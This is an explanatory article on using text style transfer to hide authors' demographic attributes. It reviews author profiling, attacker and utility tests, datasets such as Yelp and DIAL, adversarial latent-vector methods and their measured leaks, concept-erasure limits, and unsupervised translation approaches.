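# How text style transfer removes attributes from text, and why its effect on privacy was rarely tested

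## What style transfer does and how writing reveals its author

Text style transfer automatically rewrites a text to change one property while keeping the rest of its meaning. A system might turn a formal request into a casual one, a complaint into praise, or a review that sounds like a woman's into one that sounds like a man's. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2021) describes the task as learning p(t′ | s, t), the probability of an output text t′ given an input text t and a desired property s. In its example, t is "Please, let us know of your needs", s is informality, and t′ is "What do you want?" A good output has the desired property, keeps the content and reads as if a person wrote it.

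Researchers also saw in these systems a way to protect people, because the manner in which someone writes carries information about them.

### How wording gives an author away

Author profiling means inferring a writer's traits, such as age or gender, from the text alone, even if the writer never mentions them. In *How to Keep Text Private?*, Sousa and Kern (2022) distinguish private information stated in a text, such as a name or a location, from information a reader can infer, such as a political view. They add that deleting the explicit mention does not always prevent the inference.

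Reddy and Knight (2016), in *Obfuscating Gender in Social Media Writing*, quote part of a tweet: "OMG I'm sooooo excited!!!" Most classifiers (programs trained on labelled examples to sort texts into categories) would label its author a woman because of "omg", the stretched "so" and the repeated exclamation marks. In their Twitter data, "bro", "game" and "dude" were among the words most associated with men, and "my", "love" and "omg" among those most associated with women. Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013), in *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, found marked differences in language use by gender and age in the Facebook messages of 75,000 volunteers.

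Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a small neural network to choose between two values of a trait after reading a single tweet. Both values were equally common, so guessing would be right half the time. The network was right 83.9% of the time on a "race" label that actually tracks dialect, 67.7% on gender, and 64.8% on whether the author was under 35. The gender and age predictions are weak evidence about any one person, but a profiler often has more than one tweet. Reddy and Knight cite a report by Twitter of over 90% accuracy on gender, using both text and profile information.

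*SPARC* (2026), a paper on inferring attributes from transcribed speech, traces this research from competitions in age and gender prediction in 2013 to work in 2024 that treats the same ability in large language models as a privacy risk. People have ordinary reasons to object to such inferences. Reddy and Knight mention people who live under authoritarian governments, women who try to pass as men on internet forums to avoid harassment, and a study in which Google showed fewer advertisements for high-paying jobs to users profiled as female.

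### Three goals for one sentence

Suppose the author of the excited tweet wants to post it without revealing her gender. Reddy and Knight rewrite it as "dude I'm so stoked," which keeps the message but makes a classifier more likely to label the author a man. The labelled property that a rewrite targets is called the attribute. Here the attribute is gender, which has two values in the data, and the rewrite changes it from one to the other.

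Another rewrite, "I'm very excited," would drop the signs of both groups so that the text sounds like neither. Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Style Pooling*, built a system with this aim, and it turned a teenage blogger's "it was so fricken hilarious" into "it was so utterly hilarious". An older system, which mapped the style of one age group onto that of the other, produced "it was so boring hilarious". Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick point out that where one group dominates the training texts, the supposedly neutral style may be that group's.

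Hiding an attribute is a stricter requirement than making the text sound neutral, and no single rewritten sentence can show that a system has met it. If A is the attribute and x′ is the rewritten text, the attribute is hidden when P(A = a | x′) = P(A = a) for every value a, which means that reading the text doesn't help anyone guess the attribute. For example, "I'm very excited to captain the women's team" has no gendered exclamation marks but still reveals the writer's gender.

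Changing an attribute's value can fail more completely. If a system makes every woman's tweet sound male and every man's tweet sound female, then any male-sounding tweet in that collection must come from a woman. The rewriting keeps all the information about gender and only swaps how it is expressed, which is called attribute inversion. Most papers define style transfer as changing an attribute to its other value, but privacy requires that the attribute be impossible to infer.

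The literature often uses "obfuscation" for different kinds of rewriting. *Text Style Transfer for Bias Mitigation using Masked Language Modeling* (2022) uses "gender obfuscation" for converting reviews from female to male, and bias removal for moving a biased text to a neutral one. Reddy and Knight use "obfuscating" for any rewrite towards a label that the user picks, even one that exaggerates the user's actual gender.

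### What a privacy test consists of

A privacy test needs an attacker, usually a classifier that predicts the attribute from the rewritten text. The attacker's accuracy means little unless it is compared with chance, the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. With two equally common values, chance is 50%. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models could infer the traits of survey respondents from single Twitter posts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, by then an older model, was right about race 79% of the time. Always guessing "White" would have scored the same, because 79% of the respondents were white. The model identified 96% of the white respondents correctly and 17% of the Black ones. Its accuracy on gender was 69%, a modest gain over the 54% expected from always guessing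 the more common gender.

How well a model identifies an author also depends on how the question is asked. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three exam answers to match with three age-and-gender labels, so chance was one in three. Claude Fable 5 got 94% of the assignments right. Three other models did no better than chance while reporting an average confidence of 73 to 88%. When Lee removed the labels and asked for an age, Claude Fable 5 got the youngest writer right only 26% of the time, counting guesses within three years and ranges that included 17. Three short texts on one topic cannot give an error rate for writing in general, but the model and texts were the same in both tests.

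An accuracy below chance is no better for privacy than an accuracy above it. Take 1,000 reviews, half by women and half by men, and a classifier that is right about 840 of them. After a system has flipped the apparent gender of every author, the same classifier might be right about 160. An attacker who knows what happened reverses each answer and is right about 840 again. (This depends on both groups having gone through the system. If it rewrites only the women's reviews, nearly everything sounds male, the classifier falls to about 50%, and the attacker has to look for traces of the rewriting.)

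The classifier in this example is a fixed attacker because it was trained only on original texts. An adaptive attacker knows about the rewriting and either adjusts for it, as here, or trains on rewritten texts. In *Preventing Author Profiling through Zero-Shot Multilingual Back-Translation*, Adelani, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used a fixed attacker. They trained BERT, a widely used language model from Google, to predict race or gender labels. This is a fair model of a company that runs one off-the-shelf profiling tool over everything it collects, but a poor model of someone who wants to identify the users of a particular rewriting program.

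A program that replaces every text with "hello" hides the attribute from all attackers, but its output is useless. So the test also needs a utility task, a second task that the rewritten texts must still serve. Adelani and colleagues ran a sentiment classifier on the same rewritten tweets and reviews that the attacker received. For telephone conversations, they used a classifier of dialogue acts, which are the functions of utterances, such as proposing a date or turning one down. If the two measurements used different texts, a system could look private on one collection and useful on another.

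An attacker can also try to identify the author by name or account, instead of inferring a trait that millions share. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, one at a time and with no list of candidates. The model named the reviewer of 55% of them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, re-identified users of the forum Hacker News from their pseudonymous profiles with a language-model agent that could search the internet.

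A rewrite that hides an author's gender perfectly could still let an attacker identify the author if it leaves in citations of the author's own work. On a separate set of public reviews, Fable 5.2 named the reviewer 80% of the time when the review cited the reviewer's own work and 17% of the time when it did not. An attacker who knows the author's name rarely needs a classifier to find out the gender.

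### The datasets that recur

Reviews from Yelp, a site where customers rate businesses, come in two versions, one labeled by sentiment (positive or negative) and the other by the reviewer's gender. Reddy and Knight inferred gender by looking up each user's first name in the US list of baby names for 1990, and kept the user if over 80% of the babies with that name had the same gender. Adelani and colleagues matched the two versions to build a test set of 4,000 reviews with both labels, so they could run the attacker and the utility task on the same reviews.

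The DIAL tweets, collected for *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016), need the most care. Papers usually describe their label as race, but nobody asked the people who wrote the tweets. Blodgett and colleagues took tweets with a known location, looked up the racial make-up of the surrounding census block group (typically 600 to 3,000 people), and fitted a statistical model that combined these figures with the words of the tweets. They call the census figures only a "rough proxy" for an author's likely demographics. They also note that some African Americans don't speak African American English and that some of its speakers aren't African American.

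Elazar and Goldberg then kept only the tweets to which the model assigned a race with more than 80% confidence. Because the wording helped decide the label, a classifier can recover the label from the wording unusually well, which partly explains the 83.9%. The label makes more sense as dialect (African American English or Standard American English) than as race.

PAN16, named after a series of text forensics competitions, contains up to 1,000 tweets from each of 436 Twitter users. Annotators took the users' ages and genders from their LinkedIn profiles, so these labels do not depend on the wording of the tweets. VerbMobil is a collection of telephone conversations about scheduling appointments. Its English part has over 10,000 utterances, but only 6,538 are labeled with the speaker's gender, which is very few for a system that must learn a style from examples.

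### The terms for the systems

In linguistics, style is roughly how one says something and content is what one says. Style transfer research defines the terms more loosely. According to the survey *Text Style Transfer* (2020), style usually means whatever attribute label the texts of a corpus carry, including sentiment and political slant, and content is the meaning that should survive the change. One system in the comparison by Adelani and colleagues turned "this hotel seems to be very poorly run" into "this hotel seems to be very clean". This counts as a change of style, although it reverses the reviewer's verdict. By the same definition, "husband" in "me and my husband" is a matter of style, and a system may replace it with "wife". The author then seems to be a man, but the sentence is no longer true.

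Ideally, a system would learn from parallel data, which are pairs of sentences that say the same thing in two styles, such as Shakespeare's lines and their modern English versions. Few such collections exist, and they are especially hard to build for author attributes such as gender, because a review written by a woman normally has no counterpart written by a man that says the same thing. Systems therefore usually learn from non-parallel data, which are two sets of texts with different labels and no matched sentences between them.

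Many style transfer systems are neural networks with two parts. An encoder reads a sentence and turns it into a latent vector, a list of typically several hundred numbers. A decoder starts from that list and writes a sentence, one word at a time. When the pair is trained to reproduce the input sentence, it is called an autoencoder, and it needs no parallel data because each sentence is its own correct answer.

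For style transfer, the decoder also receives the attribute label. In the notation of *Neural Language Generation* (2020), the encoder E computes z = E(x, y) from a sentence x and its label y, and the decoder, called the generator G, produces a sentence from y and z. Training reduces the reconstruction loss, −log p(x | y, z), which is small when the decoder assigns the original sentence a high probability. To rewrite the sentence, one keeps z and gives the decoder the other label. This works only if z does not contain the old label, because otherwise the decoder can take the style from z instead of the new label.

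A discriminator is a classifier used to keep the label out of the latent vector z. It learns to predict the attribute from z while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. The discriminator's failure is weak evidence that the attribute is gone. Elazar and Goldberg trained an encoder for a sentiment task against a discriminator until the discriminator's accuracy on the dialect label was 49.0%, no better than guessing. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of identical design on the same data. It reached 56.0% accuracy, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the earlier training. Their encoder fed a classifier and did not rewrite text, but the same caution applies to any system whose own discriminator is the only evidence that an attribute has been removed.

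Adelani and colleagues sort style transfer systems into three families. Some separate content from style in the latent vector and let the decoder supply the new attribute. Others treat the two styles as two languages and learn to translate between them without paired sentences. The rest delete attribute markers, which are words and phrases much more frequent under one label than under the other, and replace them with markers of the wanted label.

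## Separating content from style in a latent vector

Reconstruction alone does not train an autoencoder to keep the old style out of its latent vector z, so the systems in this family add something to the training to remove it. *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment* (Shen, Lei and colleagues, 2017) presented an early system of this kind and also examined when the task has a solution.

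### When unpaired texts determine the answer

Shen and colleagues assume that each sentence is generated by drawing a style y from a distribution p(y), then a content z from a distribution p(z), and then the sentence x from p(x | y, z), the distribution of sentences that express z in style y. The distribution p(z) is the same for every style. Two sentences are counterparts if they have the same z.

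Suppose X₁ is a collection of negative restaurant reviews and X₂ a collection of positive ones. Rewriting a positive sentence as a negative one requires knowing which sentences are counterparts, which means knowing the joint distribution

p(x₁, x₂ | y₁, y₂) = ∫ p(z) p(x₁ | y₁, z) p(x₂ | y₂, z) dz.

The collections show only the two marginals, p(x₁ | y₁) and p(x₂ | y₂). These describe how common each negative or positive sentence is, but not which negative sentence matches which positive one.

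By Proposition 1 of the paper, the marginals can determine the joint distribution only if any two different styles y and y′ produce different distributions, p(x | y) ≠ p(x | y′). If two styles produced the same distribution, a system could not tell from the data whether two collections of text shared a style or differed in style, so it could not tell whether the correct rewriting would change anything.

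The condition fails for the most common choice of p(z), the Gaussian N(0, I), which is a round cloud of points centred on the origin. Suppose a style turns z into x = Az + b plus some noise, where A is a matrix and b a shift. If b = 0 and A is a rotation, the cloud looks the same afterwards because it is round. The two clouds alone don't show whether the style rotated the points by 10 degrees or by 90, so no method can use them to match each point in one cloud to its counterpart in the other.

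A less symmetric distribution of z reduces the ambiguity. Shen and colleagues state that the ambiguity disappears if z comes from a mixture of Gaussians in which two components have different covariances. This condition is too weak, because two components centred on zero, with covariances I and 2I, look the same after any rotation. The intuition is sound, though, because few transformations map a mixture onto itself if its clusters have distinct shapes and lie in distinct places.

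The same ambiguity can arise with words. If half the sentences in both collections are about pizza and half about sushi, and reviewers write about the two dishes in the same way, then a system could swap the dishes whenever it changed the sentiment. It would turn complaints about pizza into praise of sushi and still match both collections perfectly. The system that Shen and colleagues built turned "i love the ladies here!" into "i hate the doctor here!", changing the subject as well as the sentiment.

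They conclude from these examples that the content z should carry most of the complexity of a sentence, and the style y should have a fairly simple effect on it. This is an argument against the variational autoencoder (VAE), which adds a penalty to an autoencoder to pull the latent vectors towards a simple distribution such as N(0, I).

### From aligned vectors to aligned sentences

Training starts with the reconstruction loss, summed over both collections:

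L_rec = E[−log p(x₁ | y₁, E(x₁, y₁))] + E[−log p(x₂ | y₂, E(x₂, y₂))].

E(x₁, y₁) is the vector from the encoder, and the generator G supplies the probabilities. Shen and colleagues require E(x₁, y₁) and E(x₂, y₂) to have the same distribution, so that the two collections share one content distribution. If this held exactly, the vector z would be independent of the label, and an attacker could learn nothing about the label from z.

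A discriminator D enforces the constraint approximately. It receives a vector and estimates the probability that the sentence came from X₁. Its loss is

L_adv = E[−log D(E(x₁, y₁))] + E[−log(1 − D(E(x₂, y₂)))],

which is small when D sorts the vectors correctly. The whole objective is

min over E and G, max over D, of L_rec − λ L_adv.

Because of the minus sign, D maximizes the objective by making L_adv small. The encoder and generator are trained to keep L_rec small, and the encoder is also trained to make L_adv large. The weight λ sets how much fooling the discriminator matters relative to accurate reconstruction. If D were always the best possible classifier, the encoder would maximize L_adv by making the two distributions of z identical. In practice, D is a small network trained for a limited number of steps.

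This version, the aligned autoencoder, works poorly. The generator writes one word at a time and uses each word as the next input, so a small mismatch in z can grow along the sentence until the output resembles neither collection. Shen and colleagues therefore compared sentences instead of vectors. If the three-step account is true, positive reviews rewritten as negative ones should resemble real negative reviews as a population. The cross-aligned autoencoder has two discriminators. D₁ compares real sentences from X₁ with rewritten sentences from X₂, and D₂ does the same in the other direction. The objective becomes L_rec − λ(L_adv1 + L_adv2).

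Training relies on calculating how a small change in the network would change the loss. This doesn't work if the generator picks a single word out of 10,000, because that choice doesn't change gradually. The generator instead passes on its probabilities for all the words, sharpened until nearly all the probability falls on one of them. The discriminators take as input the generator's internal states as it generates text, rather than the words.

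Shen and colleagues trained their models on 250,000 negative and 350,000 positive sentences from Yelp. A separate sentiment classifier found the intended sentiment in 78.4% of the cross-aligned system's rewrites, 48.3% of the aligned autoencoder's and 23.2% of a variational autoencoder's. Human judges, who also checked whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, accepted 41.5% of the cross-aligned system's.

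A second experiment replaced words with code words using a secret one-to-one key. The systems had to learn to decode them from 200,000 plain sentences and 200,000 different encoded ones. Bleu scores the output from 0 to 100 by how many word sequences it shares with the correct answer. With every word replaced, the cross-aligned system scored 57.4, the aligned autoencoder 7.2, and a translation system trained on matched pairs 97.2. The cipher is a favourable case because both sets of sentences came from the same pool of reviews, so their content distributions were equal by construction, and the key changed only the words.

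### Other ways to keep the style out

*Toward Controlled Generation of Text* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) applies the discriminator to the generated sentence. Its system is a VAE whose latent representation has two parts, an unstructured vector z and a code c for the attribute. The discriminator checks whether the sentence has the attribute that c specifies, and the generator learns to pass this check. The encoder must also be able to recover z from the sentence, so that changing c changes only that attribute. Each attribute has its own discriminator, so sentiment and tense labels can come from different datasets, and a few hundred labeled sentences are enough.

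In the comparison by Shen and colleagues, this system got the sentiment right more often than theirs (83.5% by the classifier), but judges accepted about as many of its rewrites (41.0%). Some rewrites changed the subject, as when "my appetizer was also very good and unique" became a sentence about a boyfriend and beans. Training doesn't directly penalise sentiment that stays in z; it only requires the generator to follow c when z and c disagree.

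Fu, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Style Transfer in Text*, kept a discriminator on the vector but trained the encoder to maximise the entropy of the discriminator's prediction, which is highest when every style gets the same probability. Maximising the discriminator's error instead could make it confidently wrong, and a confidently wrong classifier is as informative as a confidently right one. They supplied the new style either through a separate decoder for each style or through one decoder that receives a learned style vector along with the content.

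John, Bahuleyan and Mou (2019), in *Disentangled Representation Learning for Non-Parallel Text Style Transfer*, also encode the style. Their latent vector has a style part s of 8 numbers and a content part c of 128, and they train it with four additional losses. One loss trains a classifier to predict the sentiment from s. Another trains the encoder to prevent an adversary from predicting the sentiment from c. The other two train the encoder to make the sentence's content words predictable from c but not from s. To rewrite a sentence, the system keeps its c and replaces its s with the average s of all the training sentences in the wanted style.

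The results improved considerably, with the variational version reaching the intended sentiment 93.4% of the time on Yelp. Without the two content losses it still reached 91.2%, but the share of words in common with the original fell from 0.473 to 0.171. These losses require a definition of content, and John and colleagues counted every word except very common ones and those on a published list of sentiment words. Content is harder to define when the style is the author's gender, because a mention of a spa is plainly part of what the review is about but may also be a clue to the author's gender.

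### When the subject matter points to the author

The assumption of a single content distribution holds by construction in the cipher experiment but is doubtful for reviews. In *Counterfactual Generation with Identifiability Guarantees*, Yan, Kong and colleagues (2024) object that content and style depend on each other, since reviewers praise food as "tasty" and films as "thrilling". The assumption has a more basic problem for author attributes, because two groups of people may write about different things.

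In an invented example, 30% of women's reviews and 10% of men's mention a spa. Out of 1,000 reviews by women and 1,000 by men, 400 mention one, and women wrote 300 of those. An attacker who sees "spa" and guesses that the author is a woman is right 75% of the time. Guessing "woman" for every review that mentions a spa and "man" for the rest is right only 60% of the time over all 2,000 reviews. Several reviews by the same author can give the attacker stronger evidence. If mentions are independent from one review to the next, an author with two reviews that both mention a spa is a woman with 90% probability.

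In the three-step story, if p(z) is the same for both groups, any difference between the collections must be style, including how often people go to spas. A discriminator that compares rewritten women's reviews with real men's reviews can use the spa mentions to tell them apart until the system removes 200 of the 300. When it rewrites the men's reviews, the system has to invent 200 spa visits. Afterwards, 75% of the reviews that mention a spa are by men, which is attribute inversion, and 400 reviews misreport what the customer did. Rewriting only the women's reviews would remove the clue, since each group would then have 100 mentions, but 200 women would lose a true detail from their reviews.

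No cleverer architecture avoids this choice. Let Y be the author's attribute, C the content that the rewrite has to keep, and X′ the rewritten text. The mutual information I(X′;Y) is the average number of bits by which reading X′ reduces the uncertainty about Y, and it is zero exactly when the text does not help anyone to guess Y. If a reader can tell C from X′, then C is a function of X′, and a function of a text cannot hold more information about Y than the text does. Therefore

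I(X′;Y) ≥ I(C;Y).

If the content correlates with the attribute at all, the right-hand side is above zero, so a rewrite that preserves the content perfectly cannot hide the attribute perfectly. For mentions of a spa alone, I(C;Y) is about 0.047 bits, out of the one bit needed to determine the author's gender. This leak is small, but any method that keeps every mention of a spa must leak at least that much, and other topics that differ between the groups can raise the minimum.

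The way out is to ask for less. If C is only "a customer visited a business and liked it", it may be independent of gender, and the inequality then allows I(X′;Y) to be zero. How much has to go is the subject of *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025), which treats the removal of a concept A from any representation X. If the output Z reveals nothing about A, then

I(Z;X) ≤ H(X | A),

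where H(X | A) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows A. The proof is short. I(Z;X) is at most I(Z;X,A), which equals I(Z;A) + I(Z;X | A). The first term is zero by assumption, and the second cannot exceed H(X | A). An output that keeps u bits of X, with u above this limit, leaks at least u − H(X | A) bits about A.

In the spa example, whether a review mentions a spa carries 0.722 bits of information, and the limit is 0.675 bits. In principle, then, hiding the author's gender removes very little of this content. However, the limit may not be achievable for a given pair of X and A. Randomly deleting two thirds of the women's mentions hides the gender but keeps only about 0.27 bits, because a review without a mention may originally have had one.

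### Reading the attribute back out of the vector

The discriminator may fail to remove the attribute even when nothing ties the attribute to the content. In *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* (2018), Subramanian, Lample and colleagues tested this on a system like the one Fu and colleagues had built. They trained it on reviews seven times, with different weights λ on the adversarial loss. They then froze each encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the discriminator, to predict the input's sentiment from the encoder's vectors.

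| Weight λ of the adversarial loss | Later classifier's accuracy on test data | Discriminator's accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.8% | 89.45% |
| 0.001 | 92.6% | 85.04% |
| 0.01 | 91.3% | 75.47% |
| 0.03 | 93.5% | 61.16% |
| 0.1 | 94.5% | 57.63% |
| 1 | 86.1% | 52.75% |
| 10 | 85.2% | 51.89% |

A classifier that read the sentences themselves reached 97.7% accuracy. As λ increases, the discriminator's accuracy falls steadily to about 52%, but the later classifier's accuracy barely changes until λ reaches 1. At λ = 0.1 it is slightly higher than with no adversarial training. A likely reason is that the encoder only has to fool the current discriminator. It can encode the sentiment in a form that this discriminator cannot yet detect, and a new classifier, trained on vectors that no longer change, has time to learn to detect it.

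Subramanian and colleagues point out that testing a latent vector for an attribute is conclusive only when a classifier recovers the attribute. If the classifier fails, the vector may not contain the attribute, or the classifier may be too weak or badly trained. They left the adversarial loss out of their own rewriting model, and adding it back made the results slightly worse.

John and colleagues ran a similar test on their content vector and concluded that it was "not particularly discriminative for style". On Yelp, classifiers recovered the sentiment from it 65.8% of the time for the plain version and 69.7% for the variational version, compared with 60.2% for always guessing the more common label. The gap was larger on Amazon reviews, where the figures were 67.5% and 69.3% against 51.2%. Classifiers using the style vector, which is supposed to hold the sentiment, reached only 82.1% and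 81.0% on Amazon, so the content vector's gain over guessing was more than half as large as the style vector's.

Elazar and Goldberg did the most thorough tests, on authors' dialect, gender and age group instead of sentiment. They trained a recurrent network to encode tweets for one of two tasks: predicting whether the author had used a positive or a negative emoji, or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. Each training set had about 160,000 tweets, with equal numbers for every value of the task label and of the author attribute, so the attribute could not help with the task. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its output as the attacker. The 56.0% mentioned earlier is one of four results.

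| Task | Attribute | Attacker, encoder trained without adversary | Attacker, encoder trained with adversary | Attacker's lead over the adversary, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji sentiment | Dialect ("race") | 64.5% | 56.0% | 5.0 |
| User mention | Dialect ("race") | 71.5% | 63.1% | 9.2 |
| User mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 8.0 |
| User mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 6.9 |

The adversaries used in training ended near 50% accuracy. Adversarial training removed some information, most clearly about dialect, but lowered task accuracy by up to three points.

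They then tried to strengthen the adversary by enlarging its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, raising its weight from 1 to as much as 5, and using up to ten adversaries at once with different starting values. The best settings lowered the attacker's accuracy to 54.8% on dialect (with the emoji task), 54.1% on gender and 53.2% on age. No setting was best for all three, and combining settings did no better. With a weight of 5, accuracy on the emoji task never rose above chance, and with ten adversaries the model could not learn the main task.

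The attacker recovered the attribute more accurately when it was correlated with the task label. When 80% of the positive tweets came from one dialect group and 80% of the negative ones from the other, the attacker's accuracy was 73.5% without an adversary and 60.6% with one. With larger adversaries, the attacker's accuracy rose to between 63.8% and 69.4%.

To see what identified the writers, Elazar and Goldberg repeated the dialect experiment ten times and looked at tweets that at least nine attackers labeled correctly. These tweets contained spellings such as "Naw" and "Bestfrand" and phrases such as "Going over Bae house". Their words were rarer than those in tweets on which the attackers were split. A rare word gets few updates during training, so the adversary has few chances to neutralise it.

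Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* that part of this evidence was weaker than it looked, because the attackers had mostly learned coincidental patterns in one sample. They trained attackers to predict gender and age on the same Twitter data, then tested them on other texts. On tweets by 100 newly collected authors, the gender attacker was right 50.9% of the time for the encoder trained without an adversary and 52.6% for the one trained with an adversary. On blogs, hotel reviews and other social media, almost all the gender and age results were within about two points of chance for both encoders. The exception was age on blogs, where the attacker was right 55.1% of the time after adversarial training.

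An attacker who can only recognise patterns in one dataset does not threaten the privacy of people outside it, but one who can collect labeled texts from the same community might. Elazar and Goldberg tested this second situation. Barrett and colleagues did not retest the dialect results, which were the strongest. The table from Subramanian and colleagues covers sentiment, where an accuracy of 85% is unlikely to be a coincidence.

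Some privacy claims rely only on the discriminator's accuracy. Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018), in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, trained a review classifier against discriminators for the author's age, sex and country, so that a phone could send a vector to a server without revealing them. The discriminator's accuracy on country fell from 53.4% to 22.1%, where guessing gives 20%, and the classifier performed no worse on its main task. Elazar and Goldberg criticise relying on the discriminator's accuracy here, because nobody trained a fresh classifier on the finished vectors.

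### From the vector to the published text

An attacker who wants to profile the author of a post normally sees only the rewritten text, not the latent vector z. The decoder generates that text from z and may not use any information about the old attribute that remains there, especially since it receives an explicit instruction to write in the new style.

If a system rewrites every author's text towards the same value of the attribute, the output X′ depends on the author's attribute Y only through the latent vector z, so I(X′;Y) ≤ I(Z;Y). The text can then reveal Y only if the vector does, though it may not reveal Y even then. This guarantee doesn't hold if the system gives each author the opposite value. The text would then reveal Y even if the vector contained no information about it, because the old value determines the new one.

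In some cases the leak clearly reached the text. Subramanian and colleagues tested the single-decoder system by Fu and colleagues on Yelp sentences and found that only 18% of its outputs had the new sentiment. John and colleagues found that their copy of this system returned the input unchanged 24% of the time. The decoder received only the content vector and the new style, so the old sentiment must have come through the vector. An adversarially trained system of similar design, built by Subramanian and colleagues, produced the new sentiment 71% of the time. That figure does not show whether the old sentiment could still be recovered, because a sentiment classifier built for ordinary reviews measures only which sentiment the output appears to express.

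To test whether the text leaks the original attribute, one would run many labeled texts through the finished system, train a new classifier to predict the attribute from the outputs, and test it on outputs from authors it has not seen. Accuracy clearly above chance would show a leak. Barrett and colleagues' result is a reason to repeat the test on a separately collected sample. Accuracy at chance would mean little unless it held for several kinds of classifier, for the same reason that a failed discriminator means little. One could also convert all the texts to the same value of the attribute, then in a second run convert each text to the opposite of its original value. Comparing the two runs would separate leaks through the vector from leaks through the choice of label.

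### Later work on removing concepts and recovering content

Since 2018, researchers have worked out more precisely what it takes to remove a concept from a representation. The simplest methods find the directions in which a linear classifier separates the groups and project them out. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* reports a result by Belrose and colleagues that such a classifier fails only when all groups have the same average vector, along with a method that achieves this while changing the vectors as little as possible. Non-linear attackers can still succeed. If one group's vectors are spread evenly around a small circle and the other's around a larger circle with the same centre, the averages coincide and no straight line separates the groups, but a vector's distance from the centre identifies its group.

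Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, showed that removal can fail because of the classifier that guides it. In their example, one coordinate of a vector holds a person's profession and another holds gender, and the two correlate in the data. Even if the gender coordinate alone predicts gender perfectly, a classifier trained to leave the widest margin between the groups will also use the profession coordinate if profession helps on the examples closest to the boundary. Projecting out the classifier's direction then damages the information about profession and mixes some gender into it. Repeating the projection enough times can destroy all the information in the vector.

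Adversarial training has a related flaw, because some ways of compressing the vector can hold the gender adversary to 50% accuracy while still using gender. If one of these separates professions by a wider margin, training favors it. In experiments on four datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that adversarial training often left about as much of the unwanted concept as ordinary training did. Projection removed more useful information as the correlation grew, until the main classifier did no better than chance. Similarly, a discriminator that can predict gender from spa visits pushes the encoder to remove information about those visits.

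*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* derives functions for perfect removal that reach the limit H(X | A) for some distributions. It compares them with earlier methods, which in controlled settings either leaked a lot or lost all the useful information. Among other things, the paper assumes that no representation occurs in more than one group. Short sentences often violate this assumption, since a man and a woman can both write "great food".

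Work on identifiability, the question of when data determine the hidden variables behind them, returns to the problem of the rotated cloud. Yan and colleagues drop the assumption that content and style are independent and instead assume that style affects fewer parts of a text than content does. Tense, for example, mostly affects the verbs. They prove that, under this assumption and some technical conditions, a model that fits the texts and keeps the influence of its style variables as sparse as possible recovers the true content up to a one-to-one relabeling. The same result holds for style if, in addition, for any content variable and any style variable, each affects some part of the text that the other does not.

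Where its assumptions hold, the theorem identifies which sentences are counterparts, but it does nothing to hide an author. It lets content vary with the group that produced the text, and it requires that content and style can be computed exactly from the text. Under that requirement, every rewrite that keeps the content satisfies I(X′;Y) ≥ I(C;Y), meaning it reveals at least as much about the group as the content does. The better such a model recovers the spa visit, the more reliably its output includes it.

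## Treating a change of style as translation

A system that separates content from style needs a latent vector that no longer holds the old attribute, and discriminators did not reliably produce one. Translation does not require such a vector. A French-to-English system can keep French-specific information in its representation of a sentence, as long as the output is good English with the same meaning. A style transfer system could likewise leave the old sentiment in its vectors if the decoder produces text with the new sentiment. Ordinary translation systems learn from paired sentences, which are rarely available for style transfer. Around 2018, researchers found ways to train translation systems without pairs, and several groups adapted these methods to style.

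The literature uses "back-translation" for two techniques. Iterative back-translation trains a system on its own rewrites from one style to another. Round-trip translation translates a text into another language and back, and needs no attribute labels.

### How a translator learns without pairs

Suppose there is plenty of German text with no English translation, and a rough German-to-English system. The system translates the German sentences into clumsy English. Pairing each clumsy sentence with its German original gives training examples for an English-to-German system. Because the errors are all in the input, the new system still learns to produce real German. It can then translate real English text into German to provide training examples for the other direction. Repeating this process improves both systems.

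The procedure needs a starting point, because two untrained systems would only exchange noise. Between languages, this can be a word list made by aligning the two sets of word embeddings (lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together). In *Style Transfer as Unsupervised Machine Translation*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2018) point out that this doesn't work for style, because both collections of text are in the same language.

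They built a word table from a different calculation. To move from style s to style t, the score for replacing word x with word y is

P(y | x) ∝ P(s | x) · sim(x, y) · P(t | y).

P(s | x) is the share of x's occurrences that fall in texts of style s, P(t | y) is the share of y's occurrences in texts of style t, and sim is the similarity of the two words' embeddings. In an invented example, 90% of the uses of "hate" are in negative reviews, 95% of the uses of "love" are in positive ones, and the similarity of their embeddings is 0.6. Replacing "hate" with "love" scores 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.51, while keeping "hate" scores 0.9 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.09. A word like "food", equally common in both collections, scores highest when kept.

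Zhang and colleagues did not test gender, but the formula would treat "wife" and "husband" as it treats "hate" and "love". The two words have similar uses, and "wife" is more common in men's reviews while "husband" is more common in women's. The table would therefore change the facts of a review before any neural network processed it.

Zhang and colleagues put the table into a statistical translation system, which scores candidate sentences by adding up several features. Two of these features come from language models, which estimate how likely a sentence is. A candidate scores higher if it is likely under the model for the target style, and lower if it is likely under the model for the source style. They used this system to translate every sentence in both collections, then trained two neural systems on the resulting pairs, one for each direction.

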